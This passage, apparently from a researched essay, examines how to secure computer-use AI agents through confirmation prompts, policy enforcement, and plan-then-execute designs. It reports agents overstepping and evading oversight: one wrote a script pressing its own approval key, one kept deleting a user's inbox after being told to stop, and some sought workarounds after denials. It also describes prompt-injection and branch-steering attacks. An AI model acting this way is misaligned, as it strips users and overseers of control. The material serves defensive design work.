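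OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. On 607 test tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, the model asked, on average, 92% of the time when it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is close to 92%, so the estimate may assume that users notice every mistake when the model asks them to confirm. On certain sensitive sites, such as email, Operator also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

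OpenAI's current guide for developers has three levels of confirmation:

- The user takes over for the last step of changing a password, or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent asks immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a payment, installs newly downloaded software or changes who has access to something.
- The agent doesn't need to ask again if the original request explicitly allowed the action. This level covers signing in to a site the user named, uploading files and accepting an "are you sure?" warning.

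The guide recommends that the agent do as much safe work as possible before asking the user for approval. The agent can then describe the exact message or amount. If it asked at the start, the user would have to approve something vague.

In the phone-bill task, the agent has to sign in, download a file and upload it. If the employee's request covers all three steps, an agent that does everything right may never have to ask for approval.

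### Who decides that a click matters

Operator's model decided when to pause for the user's confirmation. A developer who copies OpenAI's levels into an agent's instructions also leaves that decision to the model. The model bases the decision on its planned action, so if it plans to click "Download bill" but hits "Submit payment", it doesn't pause before the payment.

Such misses are a practical problem. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists cases in which the model clicks near its target or on the wrong element. Small targets are the hardest to hit. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a high-resolution display shrinks to about 5 pixels when the harness reduces the screenshot to 1280 × 720.

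Jones and colleagues found that attackers can also induce an agent to skip its questions. Even telling an agent to ask doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

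The harness can ask the user instead, but it then needs a rule for when to ask that software can apply. Copilot's per-application permission is easy to apply but too broad to single out a payment. A harness that asked about every action would interrupt GPT-6 Astra's user about 19 times in a typical OSWorld task.

The question also has to appear somewhere the agent can't answer it. If it opens as a window on the agent's own desktop, the agent can click "Approve" itself. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview wrote a script that pressed the approval key. A prompt on the user's phone avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't control the phone.

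Refusing an action may not stop the agent from pursuing the task either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, reports that agents look for another way to do the task after a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but it feels like overreach if the user objected to the goal.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

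Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands is more revealing. The website Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

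If an agent asks about 92% of risky actions and the user stops 13.6% of the ones it asks about, confirmations prevent about 12.5% of all risky actions. The two rates come from different products, and users may find it easier to judge a question about sending an email than one about a typed command. Even so, a 90% reduction in risk requires users who pay close attention.

Smaller studies describe the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt asked permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the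 file contains.

Yan tested whether people do better if they set their own rules in advance. Each of the 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action let 40% of the overreach through. When a model decided which actions to ask about, 46% went through. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and 60% went through. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach it was asked about.

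Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since most people in every group were happy to let the agent phone the airport about a flight. The money and messages were also imaginary, and Yan recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment. The result is still evidence against expecting people to decide difficult permissions in advance when given the chance.

### What the prompt shows

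Better prompts help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine to a reviewer who doesn't know that the file contains the raw data.

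Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
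| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows may be due to chance. Full information made a larger difference, but it roughly doubled the time per decision, so an agent that asks often would soon tire its user. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. Half the requests in the study were bad. Real users see far fewer, so they have less reason to be alert.

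### Rules that software enforces

Software doesn't tire of checking actions as people do, so some designs replace most of the questions to the user with written rules. CSAgent, a framework that Gong and colleagues built at Zhejiang University, takes this approach. Its rules depend on the user's purpose, because the same function can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. If the user wants to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is old and in a temporary folder. If the user wants to remove a particular file, the agent may delete it only if the user named it and the system doesn't depend on it.

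The developer of an application prepares the rules before anyone uses the agent:

1. A language model reads the application's source code, finds the code that runs when someone uses each on-screen control, and records which control it belongs to.
2. Ordinary code-analysis software traces everything that code sets off.
3. The language model classifies each resulting function as harmless, safe under certain conditions, or dangerous. For the conditional ones, it predicts the purposes a user might have and writes rules for each purpose.
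4. The developer reviews the rules and supplies them with the application.

A separate service on the user's device then checks the agent's actions:

1. When the user makes a request, a language model works out its purpose and picks out details such as a recipient's name. This happens while the agent is planning, so it adds little delay.
2. When the agent chooses a click, the service looks up the coordinates in the system's own list of on-screen elements and identifies the control at that point.
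3. It finds the function for that control and the rules for the user's purpose.
4. If every rule holds, the action goes ahead. A dangerous function needs the user's explicit permission.
5. If a rule fails, the service either asks the user or tells the agent what went wrong, so that it can try something else.

For a function f and a purpose i, the condition for going ahead is

every rule in P(f, i) is true at the moment of the action,

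where P(f, i) is the set of rules for that function and purpose. This could catch the misclick in the phone-bill task. The service would find that the control under the cursor makes a payment, whatever the agent believed, and that the employee hadn't asked for one.

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks and report that 0.44% of attacks succeeded on average and that delay rose by 1.99%. On AgentDojo, where agents call tools and attackers plant instructions in the results, CSAgent cut the attack success rate from 46.61% to zero. It is less clear how much CSAgent reduced task completion, because the paper gives an average drop of 5.42% in its introduction and 15.58% in its results.

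AndroidWorld, which tests agents on phone apps, was the only benchmark with a graphical interface, and 1.21% of attacks succeeded there. The researchers wrote those attacks by pairing a user's request with an action that didn't fit it. The test therefore measures whether the rules detect a mismatch, not whether a determined attacker could get past them.

After the researchers refined the rules further, no attack succeeded on any of the benchmarks, and the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo fell by 6.76%. But they used logs from the AgentDojo tests to improve the AgentDojo rules, so the results there are probably better than they would be on new tasks.

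Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never lets an unsafe action run, but they count a conditional action as safe if it satisfies its rules. The theorem therefore shows that the software enforces the rules, not that the rules are good. They accept that nobody can write perfect rules. When they had a language model write rules for the same function several times, the versions were only about 76% similar. Choosing one version in advance at least lets a developer correct it for everyone.

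Outsiders don't have the source code for the phone company's website, so the company would have to supply the rules itself. Supplying them would be much of the work of building a narrow tool.

### Plans made before the agent looks

Another approach is to choose the steps before an attacker can influence them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two models. The first, a planner, reads the user's request but never the screen. It writes a complete program for the task, with branches for whatever might happen. The second model looks at the screen only to answer the program's queries, such as where a button is or whether a login page is open, and it can't add steps.

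Much of what happens on a screen is predictable, so the planner can plan a computer task without seeing it. It writes branches for cookie banners, for browsers that may or may not already be open, and for clicks that fail. Its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half the steps in a program were fallbacks that didn't run.

The design guarantees that text on the screen can't introduce an action the planner didn't write. A hidden request to forward the employee's messages does nothing, because the program for fetching a phone bill has no step that forwards messages.

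The loss in task success is large. Foerster and colleagues report keeping "up to 57%" of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. That figure is based on 109 tasks that an unprotected agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 with a single attempt. These models are now old, and success depended mostly on the planner, so newer models may lose less.

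An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Almost every program includes a step that closes cookie banners. In one attack, the researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advert. The program queried the second model for the banner's position, the model returned the advert's position, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Having another model check the second model's output didn't reliably prevent this without also blocking legitimate actions.

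An attacker can redirect a click even when the program takes the right branch. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same design on a task that involved upvoting a forum post. Text on the page caused the model that located the button to choose the wrong one, and in four of five runs the agent downvoted a different post, although the program ran exactly as written.

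### A new program for each step

Secure-CUA, the system that Choudhary and colleagues built in response, writes a small program for each action instead of one for the whole task. It also hides untrusted content from the model that locates buttons. Suppose a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's "Description" field, and the review contains an instruction to paste it into "Title" instead. The system works as follows:

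1. It covers the review and any adverts with labelled blanks, leaving the shop's own buttons and field names visible.
2. The main model sees this masked page and writes a short program: get the text of the review, then type it into "Description".
3. A separate model reads the review and returns its text. The main model never receives it.
4. A third model finds the "Description" field on the masked page.
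5. The system clicks there and inserts the text.

The review determines what the agent types, but can't change where. For each step, Choudhary and colleagues require that

a = f(T, g(U)).

Here a is the action, T is the trusted part of the screen and U is the untrusted part. The function g specifies what the system may take from U, and f specifies how it may use that information. The system must fix both functions before it reads U. It must also ensure that the click lands on the intended control whatever U contains. The researchers prove that if both conditions hold at every step, they hold for any sequence of steps, even against an attacker who adapts.

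Choudhary and colleagues ran the system on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites, with three current models and five runs each. The system completed 53.55% of the tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the single-program design. It used about 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took about three times as long.

The average loss was small, but results varied widely. In the worst case, Claude Opus 5 lost 13.4 percentage points on one site. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 20.4 points on another, perhaps because the masked page gave it less to read.

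These tasks contained no attacks, so the claim of security depends on the proof and its assumptions. Someone has to write rules that label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted, and those rules must label everything an attacker controls as untrusted. The researchers wrote the rules by hand for four sites. An ordinary desktop, with its notifications, file names and documents from many people, would be much harder to label, and they haven't yet tested one.

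Even with correct labels, the system doesn't check that the information it takes is true, so it would still pay the plumber's altered invoice.

A plan for a whole task also gives a person something to approve before the agent starts. According to Hyrax, users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them. Few users would read a 213-line program, so most would need a summary they could trust.

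### Working out what a click does

A narrow tool for paying bills might receive the call `pay_bill(account="phone", amount=45)`. A checker can read the action, account and amount, and compare them with the employee's request. If the agent makes the same payment through the screen, the checker receives only a click at (1010, 410).

Each kind of check therefore has to recover the meaning from somewhere else:

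| Check | Where it gets the meaning of a click | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks the user | The agent's own belief about what it is clicking | The agent misreads the screen or misses its target |
| CSAgent | The system's list of controls and the application's source code | The code isn't available, or the rules omit a control |
| A single program for the task | A model that looks at the whole screen | Text or images on the screen mislead the model |
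| Secure-CUA | A model that looks at the masked screen | The labels treat an attacker's content as trusted |

If the screen changes after the screenshot is taken, a click approved from the screenshot alone can land on a different button. Hossain and colleagues recommend binding an approval to the exact action and checking again if its details change. To do this on a screen, the harness would have to identify the control under the cursor again just before each click.

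Narrow tool calls can also leave out information that a check needs. A call to send `report.csv` to the auditor includes the file's name but not where its contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in tests, and when it could block actions, it cut one agent's rate of forbidden results from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor can keep this record because each tool call specifies what it reads and writes. When an agent using a screen reads a figure in one window and types it into another, the system has no record connecting the two.

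### Whether a fully checked agent is still general

Suppose that rules like CSAgent's covered every control in an application and blocked anything they didn't mention. The agent would still read the screen and move the mouse, and its skills would still be general, but it could do only what the rules allowed, under the conditions they set. In that application, it could do the same things as an agent given narrow tools with the same functions and conditions.

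A computer-use agent whose actions are checked before they take effect would keep some advantages over an agent with actual tools. It could use software that has no API. Its permitted functions could also change with the user's purpose, so the same agent could handle a fairly wide range of tasks while staying narrow in each one. For example, it could fetch a phone bill in the morning and clear out old files in the afternoon.

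That generality would extend only to software that somebody had written rules for. CSAgent's rule sets for the AndroidWorld apps average about 150 policies per app. When the agent opens a program that has no rules, the service has to block the agent, let it do anything, or ask the user. Asking seems the natural compromise, and CSAgent does this when its rules have gaps, but it means a person has to read prompts again, and more varied work produces more of them.

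Secure-CUA avoids this because it doesn't list permitted functions. It restricts how strangers' content can influence an action, and lets the main model choose any control it can see. This keeps the agent general, but it can still overreach. If an agent had no password for a login page and typed "admin" as a guess, the action would pass Secure-CUA's standard checks because the guess came from the model, not from strangers' content.
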